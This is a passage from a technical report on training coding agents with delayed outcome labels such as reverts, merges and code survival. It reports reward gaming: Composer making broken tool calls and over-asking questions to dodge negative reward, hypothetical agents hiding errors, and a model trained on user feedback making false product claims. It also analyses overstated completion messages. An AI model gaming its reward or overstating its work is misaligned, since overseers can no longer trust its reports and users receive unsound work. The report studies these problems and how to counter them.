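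A developer can instead use the overwriting described earlier, treating the session-end label as provisional. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the advertising version, which trains on each click as a "no" immediately and adds a second copy marked "yes" if a purchase follows. For agents, the first copy would be marked a success and the second a failure. This keeps the data current, but leaving both copies in the training set distorts the proportions. If 12 of 100 sessions eventually fail, the training set has 112 examples, of which 10.7% are failures rather than 12%. That distortion is small, but if half the sessions failed, failures would make up only a third of the examples. More seriously, the model has already trained on every false success by the time the correction arrives.

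Maturity weighting gives a session with no bad event so far a weight equal to its maturity, which is the share of eventual exposures that would normally have happened by its age. A session with a bad event counts fully, whatever its age. In the invented example, maturity is 1 − e^(−t/30), where t is the session's age in days, so it is 0.21 after 7 days and 0.95 after 90.

The weights help restore the balance between successes and failures. Of 1,000 week-old sessions in the example, 25 have been exposed as failures, so failures make up 2.5% of the labels. Weighting the 975 quiet sessions by 0.21 raises that share to about 11%, close to the 12% that people will eventually expose. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* also corrects for late labels by weighting examples, and its method outperformed the existing one in offline and live advertising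 tests.

However, a quiet session from three months ago now counts more than four times as much as one from last week, so the training data still lean toward older versions of the agent. The weights also don't correct for the 80 unsound sessions that nobody will expose.

The next table shows what each approach would do with the export session if it had stayed quiet until the revert on day 13.

| Approach | Label on day 7 | Label after the revert | Main drawback |
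|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 7-day window | success | success | the revert comes too late |
| Fixed 90-day window | none | failure, from day 90 | the data are three months old |
| Provisional label | success, since day 0 | failure, from day 13 | the model may already have learned from the error |
| Maturity weighting | success, at a weight of 0.21 | failure, at full weight from day 13 | older sessions count for more |

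The best choice depends on how the developer will use the label. Fixed windows suit filtered fine-tuning and evaluating finished agents, where old but reliable labels are acceptable. Maturity weights work better for a critic that the developer retrains regularly. Reinforcement learning on live sessions can rarely wait for more than the earliest outcomes, so it has to use provisional labels or a critic's predictions.

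The waiting period can differ for each kind of event. A nightly test suite gives most of its information by the next morning, while customer complaints may not start until the next release. A developer could plot the delays for each kind of event in sessions from a year ago, see where each curve flattens, and stop waiting for that kind of event at about that point.

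## Sessions that never receive an outcome label

A longer observation window doesn't help if the developer can't see what happened to the code. Ninety days without a recorded revert is some evidence that the work was sound, but only if the developer would have learned of a revert. If a user copies an agent's function into a repository that the developer can't read, the lack of a recorded revert isn't evidence either way. Coverage is the share of sessions for which the developer can observe a later outcome and attribute it to the session.

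### How few sessions have an outcome

Of the 151,837 segments in the OpenHands data, Wang, Chen and colleagues had a code-survival label for 5,349 (about 4%) and a pull-request-merge label for 9,750 (about 6%). At least 90% of segments had neither label. Finding the pull request was often not enough to measure survival, since at least 45% of the segments with a merge label had no survival label.

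Some segments have no label because they produced no code. Users often ask an agent to explain existing code, and a wrong explanation may never lead to a revert. In other segments, the agent writes code that the user tries once and throws away, or keeps on a laptop without committing. Teams also commit agents' code to private repositories and company servers that the agent's developer can't see.

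Other segments have no survival label because Wang, Chen and colleagues couldn't confidently link them to a commit, for instance when the user committed the code by hand.

Splitting conversations into segments creates a related gap. Suppose the agent writes the export function and the user replies "commit this". The reply starts a new segment, in which the agent creates the commit. That segment gets the survival label, although the agent wrote the function in the previous one. Users followed 2,359 of the labeled segments with a request to commit, push or merge, so this may happen often.

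Better record-keeping can raise coverage considerably. Using the line-by-line records described earlier, Baumann and colleagues could attribute committed lines in 47.7% of SWE-chat sessions. That figure counts whole sessions rather than segments.

### What the terms of use allow

A developer also needs permission to train on a session and to check what later happened to the code it produced. The table summarizes the training rules in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, Anthropic's *Data usage* and Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

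| Tool | Does the company train on individual users' sessions? | Does it train on business customers' sessions? |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | yes, unless the user opts out | no |
| OpenAI Codex | possibly, unless the user turns training off | not by default |
| Claude Code | only if the user's training setting is on | only if the customer opts in |
| Cursor | possibly, if Privacy Mode is off | possibly, if Privacy Mode is off |

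Permission to train on a session doesn't necessarily include permission to track what happens to its code afterward. GitHub hosts both an agent and many repositories, so it could link the two more easily than most companies. But GitHub says it doesn't train models on the stored contents of private repositories. It may train on private code that passes through Copilot during a session. In the export example, that would cover the function as the agent wrote it, but apparently not the colleague's fix on day 4. GitHub also stops collecting data when a user opts out, so if a user opts out during the observation window, GitHub could have the session but no later interactions.

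Cursor's wording is broader. With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may store and train on "codebase data" and "editor actions", which could include a user undoing the agent's edit days later. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in a version dated September 3, 2026, after Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company.

Cursor may soon have more outcome data. Constantin's *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (2026) reports that on August 17 Cursor began rolling out Origin, which hosts repositories and pull requests and is on by default for paid plans. Cursor could then hold the records of a session, its merge and any later revert, which would make it much easier to attribute outcomes to sessions. But Cursor had published no data terms for Origin at launch, and Open Source For You's *SpaceX-Owned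 Cursor Launches GitHub Alternative* lists use of the data for training among the open questions.

Retention periods also limit linking. Anthropic keeps sessions for five years if an individual user allows training, but normally for only 30 days if the user doesn't, or if the session belongs to a business customer. The median defect in Patel and colleagues' benchmark was fixed after 88 days, when a 30-day log would already be gone. A business that wants to study its own sessions has the same problem, because Claude Code keeps local transcripts for 30 days unless the business changes the default. Anthropic also asks some users to share a transcript after they rate a session, but it rules out training on those transcripts.

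Three of the four companies exclude business customers by default. Business customers are the users most likely to have code reviewers, nightly tests and paying customers who complain, so the sessions with the most evidence about later outcomes may be the hardest to use.

### Why labeled sessions are unusual

Work gets a merge label only if somebody thought it was worth proposing to the project. One of Wang, Chen and colleagues' critics accepted almost every segment in their test set and was right about 75% of them, so teams had merged roughly three-quarters of the pull requests behind those segments.

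That rate gives very little information about the other segments. Suppose that it holds for all 9,750 segments with a merge label and that a merge always means the work is sound. About 5% of all segments would then be known successes and 2% known failures. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 5%, if every unlabeled segment failed, to 98%, if every one succeeded.

The same selection affects how researchers evaluate a critic. Wang, Chen and colleagues drew their test set only from segments linked to an outcome. Their results show how well a critic ranks work that reached a pull request, but the critic might do better or worse on work the user abandoned.

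Complaints and bug reports can distort the labels in the opposite direction. If an agent writes a login page and a rarely used internal report to the same standard, people will find more of the login page's faults. A developer who counts only sessions with a confirmed outcome would see many failures from popular features, and the agent would look worse for having worked on them.

The next table shows how much this matters when 800 of 1,000 sessions are sound, as in the earlier examples. It assumes that every label is correct and that the developer estimates the success rate using only labeled sessions.

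| Coverage of sound work | Coverage of unsound work | Labeled successes | Labeled failures | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 10% | 2% | 80 | 4 | 95% |
| 5% | 10% | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 | 44% |

The size of the error depends only on the ratio of the two coverage rates:

estimated odds of success = true odds × (coverage of sound work / coverage of unsound work).

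Low coverage by itself makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Raising every coverage rate in the table fivefold wouldn't change any of the estimates.

Unequal coverage can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose agent A produces sound work 80% of the time, and its sound and unsound sessions are equally likely to get labels. Agent B produces sound work 70% of the time, but its users are five times as likely to submit sound work as unsound work. From the labeled sessions, the developer would estimate 80% for A and 92% for B, and might switch to the worse agent.

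A training set of labeled successes will also have a different mix of tasks, with many changes from pull requests and few explanations or one-off scripts. A model fine-tuned on it will therefore get little training on the last two.

### Weighting by the inverse of the chance of being labeled

Inverse probability weighting corrects for some of this. The developer estimates π(x), the chance that a session with features x gets a label, where x might include the type of task, the programming language and whether the project uses pull requests. Each labeled session then counts 1/π(x) times. With the label L equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the estimated success rate is

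(sum of L/π(x) over labeled sessions) / (sum of 1/π(x) over labeled sessions).

Here is an invented example with 10,000 sessions of two kinds.

| | One-off scripts | Team projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Sound sessions | 3,600 (60%) | 3,600 (90%) |
| Chance of a label | 2% | 10% |
| Labeled sessions | 120 | 400 |
| Labeled sessions that are sound | 72 | 360 |
| Weight of each label | 50 | 10 |

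Without weights, the developer would find 432 successes among 520 labels and estimate a success rate of 83%. With weights, the successes add up to 72 × 50 + 360 × 10 = 7,200 out of 10,000, which gives the true rate of 72%. The method works here because the labeled scripts and the labeled team projects are each typical of their group.

Weighting fails when the chance of a label depends on soundness in a way that the features don't capture. Suppose people share 3% of their sound scripts but only 0.5% of their unsound ones, which gives 108 labeled successes and 12 labeled failures. Coverage of scripts is still 2%, so the weights stay the same, but now both kinds of session appear to be 90% sound, and the weighted estimate is 90%, no better than the unweighted one. Statisticians call such labels missing not at random, and the developer couldn't detect the problem from the labeled sessions.

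Weighting also can't account for sessions that have no chance of a label. If the agent answers a question without writing code, the session will never have a merge outcome. Giving more weight to labeled sessions can't fill that gap unless the developer assumes that answering questions and writing code succeed equally often.

Very small chances of getting a label also cause problems. If only one session in 1,000 of some kind gets a label, that session counts 1,000 times, and a single attribution error could noticeably change the result. Even with the moderate weights in the example, the 520 labels give an estimate only about as precise as 294 equally weighted labels would.

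In a random audit, the developer sets each session's chance of selection and so doesn't have to guess π(x). In the example with selectively shared scripts, 9,480 sessions have no label and 71% of them are sound. If reviewers inspected 200 of these at random, they would typically find about 142 sound ones. Combining that result with the 520 existing labels gives an estimate that about 72% of all sessions are sound, plus or minus about six percentage points. The reviewers would need permission to read the sessions and some way to judge the work, such as running new tests.

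### How training can make an agent avoid labels

The agent's behavior can also leave a session without a label. Jackson and colleagues described two cases in Cursor's March 2026 account of training Composer on live user responses.

In each training cycle, software in the editor first converts users' reactions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of Composer, turns the signals into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the model that Cursor is training. Under Cursor's terms, these data can come only from users with Privacy Mode off.

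Jackson and colleagues report an improvement to Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it published them without giving sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to last to count as persisting. Users may have complained less partly because the responses came faster.

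One of the two failures involved tool calls, the commands through which Composer reads files or runs programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1, failure earns −1 and a discarded example earns 0. If Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so a broken call, which is discarded, is the better choice. Broken calls could become more likely without being rewarded directly, because training made failed attempts less likely and left more probability for other responses. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call earns −1, the honest attempt becomes the better choice.

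In the other failure, mentioned at the start of the report, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept this incentive from ever reversing, and that the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

An agent can look better when its edit rate falls. Suppose it receives 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and that 90% of its edits persist on the easy requests and 40% on the risky ones. If it attempts every request, 80 of its 100 edits persist. If it answers each risky request with a question instead of an edit, 72 of its 80 edits persist. Its persistence rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users end up with 8 fewer lasting edits.

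Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't count every question as a failure. It changed the reward function to stabilize the edit rate, but the post doesn't describe the change.

Labels based on later outcomes could create similar incentives. If a developer rewards code survival but discards segments without an attributable commit, an agent might learn to leave the user to commit any work it is unsure about. Inverse weighting wouldn't correct for this unless the developer could measure which work the agent was unsure about. It is more practical to track coverage for each version of the agent, especially on difficult tasks, and to investigate when it falls. A fall in coverage while measured success rises is suspicious.

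Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so they react badly, and each attempt at cheating becomes something like a bug report. This helps only if the reaction reaches the training system. Broken tool calls probably annoyed users, but that annoyance couldn't affect the reward while Cursor was discarding those examples. Cursor caught the excessive questions through its own monitoring. Users also can't react to faults they haven't noticed, and most of Composer's feedback comes within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

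## What happens when models are trained on outcome labels

Few published experiments train a model on what later happened to an agent's code. In the most complete one, Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a critic on OpenHands sessions, using merges and code survival as labels. They then used survival and the critic's scores to pick examples for fine-tuning a coding model. They measured survival only up to the merge, so a later revert doesn't change the label.

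### How the OpenHands critic learns

Because so few segments have an outcome label (about 4% for survival and 6% for merging), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the critic two tasks. It predicts success, which it learns from the labeled segments, and it predicts the 24 features, such as skipped tests, that o3 had marked in all of them. In outline, the training loss for one segment is

loss = error on the features + error on success (only if the segment has an outcome label).

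For a yes-or-no prediction, the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave the correct answer. If the critic gives success a probability of 0.9, the error is 0.11 when the segment succeeded and 2.30 when it failed. The critic learns from the features to recognize careless or confused work in every segment, and learns from the outcome labels how such work relates to success.

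The researchers tried three ways to turn survival into a target. Two were the rules described earlier, which require every line or at least half of the lines to survive. In the third, the critic predicted the share of lines that survived, and its penalty was the squared error. For segment B in the earlier example, where 95% of the lines survived, the three targets are 0, 1 and 0.95.

The critic is a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with four billion parameters. It takes about one second per segment, while o3 takes 17 seconds to mark the features. It reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the earliest part of anything longer. A tenth of the real segments have about 69,000 tokens or more, so the critic sometimes evaluates a segment without its beginning.

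### Results on sessions kept out of training

The researchers tested the critics on 1,547 segments from 386 conversations held out from training. All had a merge label, and 1,083 also had a survival label. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

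| Training data | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes, without the features | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 (every line), 0.54 (at least half), 0.51 (share) |

The critics trained only on benchmark attempts did no better than guessing, so a developer who wants to predict the outcomes of real work needs at least some of those outcomes to train on.

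The table doesn't show that survival is a better training label than merging, although OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) draws that conclusion from the scores of 0.69 and 0.58. Each critic was tested on the outcome it was trained on, so survival may just be easier to predict. Without the features, the scores are nearly the same, at 0.64 and 0.65. A fairer test would score both critics on the same outcome, preferably on segments that people had inspected.

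The features also had an inconsistent effect: they raised the score for survival only when the target was full survival, and they lowered the score for merging. With about 1,000 test segments, the standard error of an AUC is roughly 0.016 even if the segments are independent, so the rise from 0.65 to 0.69 is weak evidence of an improvement. The gap between 0.69 and 0.54 is much too large to be due to chance. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because all the survival critics appear to have been tested against the same threshold for success, and at least one must have been trained on a different threshold.

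An AUC of 0.69 is modest for a source of labels. At its normal threshold, the best survival critic accepted 87% of the successes, and 60% of the segments it accepted were successes. About 54 of every 100 test segments succeeded. Of those 100, the critic would accept about 47 successes and 31 failures and correctly reject the other 15 failures. Its labels would therefore be right for about 62 segments, compared with 54 if every segment were labeled a success.

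### Choosing among several attempts

A critic can also choose the best of several attempts at a task. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, with four attempts per task by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. They focused on the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, because the choice makes no difference on the rest. Choosing an attempt at random solved 57.9% of these tasks.

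| Critic | Tasks solved by its choice among eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 45.6% |
| Merging, without features | 57.1% |
| Merging, with features | 72.1% |
| Survival, without features | 63.6% |
| Every line survives, with features | 73.8% |
| At least half survive, with features | 72.1% |
| Share of lines, with features | 45.6% |

Three critics trained with the features scored between 72.1% and 73.8%, a difference of two or three tasks. One of them was trained on merges, and another had predicted survival in real sessions only slightly better than chance. The features therefore seem to have contributed more to this result than the choice of outcome. Over all 500 tasks, the best critic's gain was 4.6 percentage points.

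Some of that gain may come from recognizing which model made each attempt. The best critic gained only 3.9 points when all four attempts came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. Two differently trained critics both scored 45.6% on the combined attempts, as would happen if both nearly always chose the weaker model's attempt. In that case, a critic that always chose the stronger model's attempt would score about 70% without judging the work. This is an inference, because the researchers don't report which model's attempts each critic chose.

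In another test, the critic accepted the first attempt that scored above 0.5. The best survival critic gained 17.7 points over random choice and needed 1.35 attempts on average. The benchmark-trained critic gained 12.9 points and needed 5.12 attempts, so training on real outcomes helped most clearly by reducing the number of attempts.

### Fine-tuning on code that survived

In the experiment closest to relabeling, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested whether outcomes can be used to pick better training examples. They took the 3,673 segments in which every line survived to the merge and built two more sets of the same size from the full collection, one with the segments the critic scored highest and one chosen at random. They fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, on each set with the same amount of computation and tested the results on SWE-bench Verified.

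| Training examples | Tasks solved out of 500 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 231 | 46.2% |
| Segments chosen by the critic | 239 | 47.8% |
| Segments with full survival | 252 | 50.4% |

Training on random sessions did not help, and training on surviving code gave the best result, 3.8 points above the base model. This ordering is consistent with outcome labels being helpful, but 500 tasks are too few to be sure the ordering is real.

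The standard error of a rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 2.2 points here. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, and the 95% interval for the gain would run from −2.4 to +10.0 points. Detecting a true gain of 3.8 points four times out of five would require about 2,700 tasks per model.

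Both models took the same tasks, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than that. Its standard error is roughly √d/500, where d is the number of tasks that only one of the two models solved. If d were 100, the standard error would be 2.0 points. The gain would be significant at the usual 5% level only if d were below about 94, and the researchers don't report d. They also report only one result for each training set, without error bars, and a second training run might change the scores by a few tasks.

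The 3.8-point result is therefore promising but needs repeating. The critic's gain of 1.2 points, or six tasks, is much too small to distinguish from chance.

The survival set contained only merged code changes and the random set presumably did not, so the model may have improved because it trained on more coding work, rather than because that work was successful. Training on a third set, drawn at random from all segments with a traceable commit whether or not the code survived, would separate these explanations.

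### Other training on feedback from real use

No published experiment appears to train a coding agent on reverts after the merge, later CI failures or bug reports. Kraishan and others measure some of these outcomes without training on them. They found that Codex had the fewest reverts, but Claude Code had the least follow-up activity relative to the size of its changes, so the choice of outcome to train on would matter. A direct test could fine-tune two copies of the same model on equally large sets of sessions from the same pool, one set chosen by session-end labels and the other by labels revised after 90 days.

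The largest related experiment uses session-end labels. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team trained on 125,528 records of engineers working with a coding assistant. After the opening request, 76.6% of the user replies were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive.

Discarding the badly received work did not help. With ordinary fine-tuning on everything, the model averaged 41.8% on three SWE-bench benchmarks. The average fell to 37.2% when the researchers gave negatively received text no weight and to 35.1% at a weight of 0.5, but rose to 44.4% at 0.8. Dropping whole records labeled as failed or abandoned brought no significant gain. The scores don't change steadily with the weight, so some of the variation may be noise, but they suggest that models can learn much from failed work. Wang, Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by keeping their training sets the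 same size.

The Qwen Team got better results with Span-KTO, which treats everything the agent did in response to one user request as a unit. For each unit that drew a positive or negative reply, the method computes the ratio of the text's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen copy of the original model. Training raises this ratio for units that drew positive replies and lowers it for those that drew negative ones. Neutral text gets ordinary fine-tuning.

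Span-KTO solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, it scored 28.1% compared with 14.8%. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint, so they may all be inflated. The result suggests that developers who relabel work from success to failure may do better to train the model against it than to remove it from the training data.

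A developer's correction can also supply the right answer. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the text that developers eventually left in place. Their system records the code before and after the cursor when the model makes a suggestion. It then tracks the text between them until the developer moves on, and a second model trims the result to the part the developer needed at that moment. Over five months, while the team kept improving this pipeline, the share of suggestions users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

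The model also learned when to suggest nothing, which can raise the acceptance rate by itself. The share of code written by the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Dong and colleagues warn that the final text may be a temporary workaround, and that their method covers minutes to hours. Over days or weeks, they expect it to be hard to tell which suggestion led to the final code, so Echo doesn't solve the attribution problem for late reverts.

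Other researchers use the content of a user's reply to find the part of a response that went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has the model evaluate its own response again after seeing the user's next message. For each token, the training signal is

log P(token | conversation, user's reply) − log P(token | conversation),

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the response. Suppose an agent's code leaves refunds out of a total and the user points this out. The choice of which amounts to add should then look less probable to the model, while the rest of the function looks about as probable as before. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) applies the method to stored logs and uses only the parts of a reply that ask for a fix. A developer could try putting a later bug report in place of the reply, but both papers work with users'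 messages in the conversation.

The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* describes a Princeton project that trains an agent while people use it by turning replies and tool results into rewards. Cursor also trains Composer on live responses, and both systems rely on signals that arrive quickly.

### Training with labels that are partly wrong

Wrong labels do measurable harm even when they come from tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning on SWE-Gym, where the model learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. Tasks whose tests could reject correct solutions supplied 19.5% of the groups of attempts that affected the model's weights. For 29 such tasks, the researchers removed the faulty checks and retested 864 attempts that had earned no reward, and 268 of them (31.0%) passed.

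Tests also commonly accept wrong solutions. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* audited three public training sets and found this problem in nearly a third of the tasks. Removing those tasks or strengthening their tests improved accuracy on tasks outside the training set. This shows that correcting labels can improve a coding agent, but it supports relabeling only indirectly because the corrections came from better tests rather than later events.

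Training can still work when some labels are wrong. Suppose 95% of sound work and 40% of unsound work get a success label. If a change in the agent's behavior raises the share of sound work by 10 percentage points, the share of success labels rises by 5.5 points. With correct labels it would rise by 10, so the errors weaken the training signal but don't reverse it.

If a developer knows a and b, a noise-corrected loss removes the error on average. Let ℓ(1) be the loss that the session would contribute if its true label were success, and ℓ(0) the loss if it were failure. The developer replaces them with

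- (ℓ(1)(1 − b) − ℓ(0)a) / (1 − a − b) for a session labeled a success
- (ℓ(0)(1 − a) − ℓ(1)b) / (1 − a − b) for a session labeled a failure

With the rates above, a success label counts as 1.09 successes minus 0.09 failures, and a failure label counts as 1.73 failures minus 0.73 successes. If 800 of 1,000 sessions are sound, 840 would get success labels and 160 would get failure labels. The corrected number of successes is 840 × 1.09 − 160 × 0.73, or 800 with unrounded weights, and the corrected number of failures is 200. The correction adds noise because each failure label has a large effect, and the weights grow without limit as a + b approaches 1.

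If people inspect 200 random coding sessions to estimate a and b, only about 40 will be unsound, and the 95% interval for b will run from about 0.25 to 0.55. Depending on which value of b in that interval the developer uses, the corrected success rate in the example could be anywhere from 84% down to 73%.

Labeling error rates also differ between kinds of work, and correcting with an average rate can make the labels worse. Suppose that 80% of an agent's work is sound, both on login code and on rarely used reports, and that sound work never gets a failure label. Unsound work gets a success label 10% of the time on login code and 70% of the time on reports. The labels would then show success rates of 82% for login code and 94% for reports. If the developer corrects both using the average error rate of 40%, the estimates become 70% and 90%. The gap grows from 12 points to 20, although the agent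 does equally well on both.

The agent can also change the labels' error rates. Suppose it starts writing code that catches every error and continues silently, so people notice fewer faults. The share of its work that is sound falls from 80% to 75%, but the share of unsound work labeled a success rises from 40% to 70%. If a, the share of sound work labeled a failure, stays at 0.05, success labels rise from 84% to 89% of the total. A correction based on the old rates would also show the share of sound work rising, from 80% to 89%, so training would reinforce the habit.

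## Whether relabeling removes the reward for overstated completion messages

An overstated completion message claims more than the work or the checks establish. If it gets failed work labeled a success, training on that label rewards the overstatement. The case for relabeling as a remedy has four premises:

1. A confident completion message raises the session-end label.
2. Later outcomes depend on the work and not on the message.
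3. A label set by later outcomes therefore gives the message no credit.
4. The reward for overstating therefore disappears.

In the notation used earlier, M can change S but not O(t), so it can't change a label computed from O(t). The first premise is plausible, but the other three hold only in part.

### Confident messages and session-end labels

Most of the evidence that model judges reward confident endings comes from other tasks, and nobody appears to have tested this directly on coding sessions.

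An experiment with shopping advice suggests how strong the incentive to overstate can become. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a small language model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training on feedback given at the end of the conversation. The model acted as a chatbot that customers had to ask about the features of three products. When it knew that the cheapest product lacked the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% after. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A coding agent is in a similar position when it hasn't run the test that would show whether its code works.

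Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that the training had mainly made its statements less likely to reflect those beliefs. The training doesn't seem to have made the model less able to identify the facts.

The effect on the label is probably smaller for a coding agent than for a shopping chatbot, which produces only words, because a judge can also examine the edits and test results in a coding session.

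### How the message changes later events

A nightly test runs the code regardless of what the agent wrote about it, so the second premise is nearly true for CI failures. Reverts, fixes and complaints depend on people, some of whom have read the agent's message and may be influenced by it.

Suppose an agent writes an export function that leaves refunds out of the total. In one version of the session, it reports, "The export works and all tests pass." In the other, it reports, "Unit tests pass. I haven't checked whether the total includes refunds." The honest report prompts a colleague to check and fix the total on day 2. If the developer counts follow-up fixes as failures, that session gets a failure label. After the overstated report, nobody checks the total until the finance team closes its books on day 31. With a 30-day observation window, that session keeps its success label.

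The size of this effect depends on the length of the window. In the earlier invented example, people eventually exposed 60% of unsound work, after an average of 30 days. Suppose those figures apply to work with overstated messages, and an honest note cuts the average delay to 3 days. By day 30, people would have exposed 60% of the honestly reported failures but only 38% of the overstated ones. By day 90, the figures would be 60% and 57%. A longer window therefore corrects for late discovery, but it can't help if a false assurance stops people from ever looking.

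Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim that gets through review may never be rechecked, because the next developer or agent reads the report instead of retracing the work. In one of their cases, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all high and critical findings. The page still requested 100 at a time, so the new default had no effect. This user objected, but someone who trusted the message could have mistaken the first 100 findings for the full list.

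*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern, that developers can become more confident in code while it becomes less safe. It draws on research by Perry and colleagues into security programming with AI suggestions, but that research didn't randomly assign people to be skeptical or involve current coding agents.

Merging depends on wording even more directly, since reviewers often read a description of the change before they decide. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored how well the descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests matched the code, using simple signs such as whether a description mentioned tests when no test file had changed. Teams merged 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with a poor match and 80.0% of the others. The poorly matched pull requests that were merged took an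 average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others.

Using merges as labels would penalize some false descriptions if reviewers rejected pull requests because of the mismatch. But much of the gap in merge rates comes from one agent. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 poorly matched pull requests, and teams merged only eight of those. Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% for poorly matched pull requests and 82% for the rest. The association remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but reviewers may have been rejecting bad or missing code rather than a bad description. The mismatch score also can't detect a plausible false claim, such as saying that a fix works when it doesn't.

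An honest request for help may also affect merging. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analyzed 80,000 pull requests from before coding agents existed. Of the eight description elements it examined, a statement of the kind of feedback wanted was the strongest predictor of both merging and reviewer engagement. These are only associations, but if such requests do attract closer review, they might help sound work get merged and also expose more faults.

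### Whether false assurance leads to more visible failures

Defenders of relabeling can reply that false assurance makes some failures easier to notice. A user who wrongly believes that an export works might send it to a customer, whose complaint then leads to a failure label. The user wouldn't send it if they knew it was unfinished.

Some false claims are exposed quickly. One user in Yang and colleagues' data reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

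Such claims also take time to deal with. In 286 cases where a user challenged a claim, the median was three further user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and the slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes. But the sample includes only claims that somebody noticed, so the figures don't measure how many false claims go unnoticed. The same limitation applies to Tang and colleagues' finding that 90.5% of the breakdowns they collected required extra effort or reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage.

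To tell whether relabeling removes the reward for overstatement, a developer needs to know what share of failures people discover after overstated messages and after honest ones. The developer could check a random sample of sessions for whether the work is sound and the message accurate, then track whether people later discover the faults in the unsound work. The comparison would have to account for difficulty, since agents may overstate more often on harder tasks, where faults may also be harder to find.

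A randomized experiment would be more convincing. The developer could use a program to flag unsupported claims, then show corrections to a random half of users and the usual message to the rest, so that the code would be the same in both groups on average. The developer would record when people found each fault and how much harm it did, and inspect the work at the end for faults nobody had found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between discovery rates of 60% and 40%, the experiment would need about 95 unsound sessions in each group, or about 950 flagged sessions in total if one in five is unsound.

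### How much of the advantage remains

The third premise applies only to sessions labeled from later outcomes. Often only a very small share of sessions receive such an outcome, and if the developer overwrites a label only when one arrives, the rest keep their session-end labels.

Suppose, for illustration, that failed work gets a success label 80% of the time when the agent overstates it and 30% of the time when the agent reports it honestly. Overstating then has an advantage of 50 percentage points. Let c₁ be the share of overstated failures that later outcomes catch, and c₂ the share of honestly reported failures that they catch. If the first label doesn't affect which failures get caught, the remaining advantage is

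80 × (1 − c₁) − 30 × (1 − c₂).

| Overstated failures caught | Honestly reported failures caught | Overstated failures still labeled successes | Honestly reported failures still labeled successes | Advantage of overstating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| 4% | 4% | 76.8% | 28.8% | 48 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 15% | 25 |
| 40% | 60% | 48% | 12% | 36 |
| 85% | 60% | 12% | 12% | 0 |

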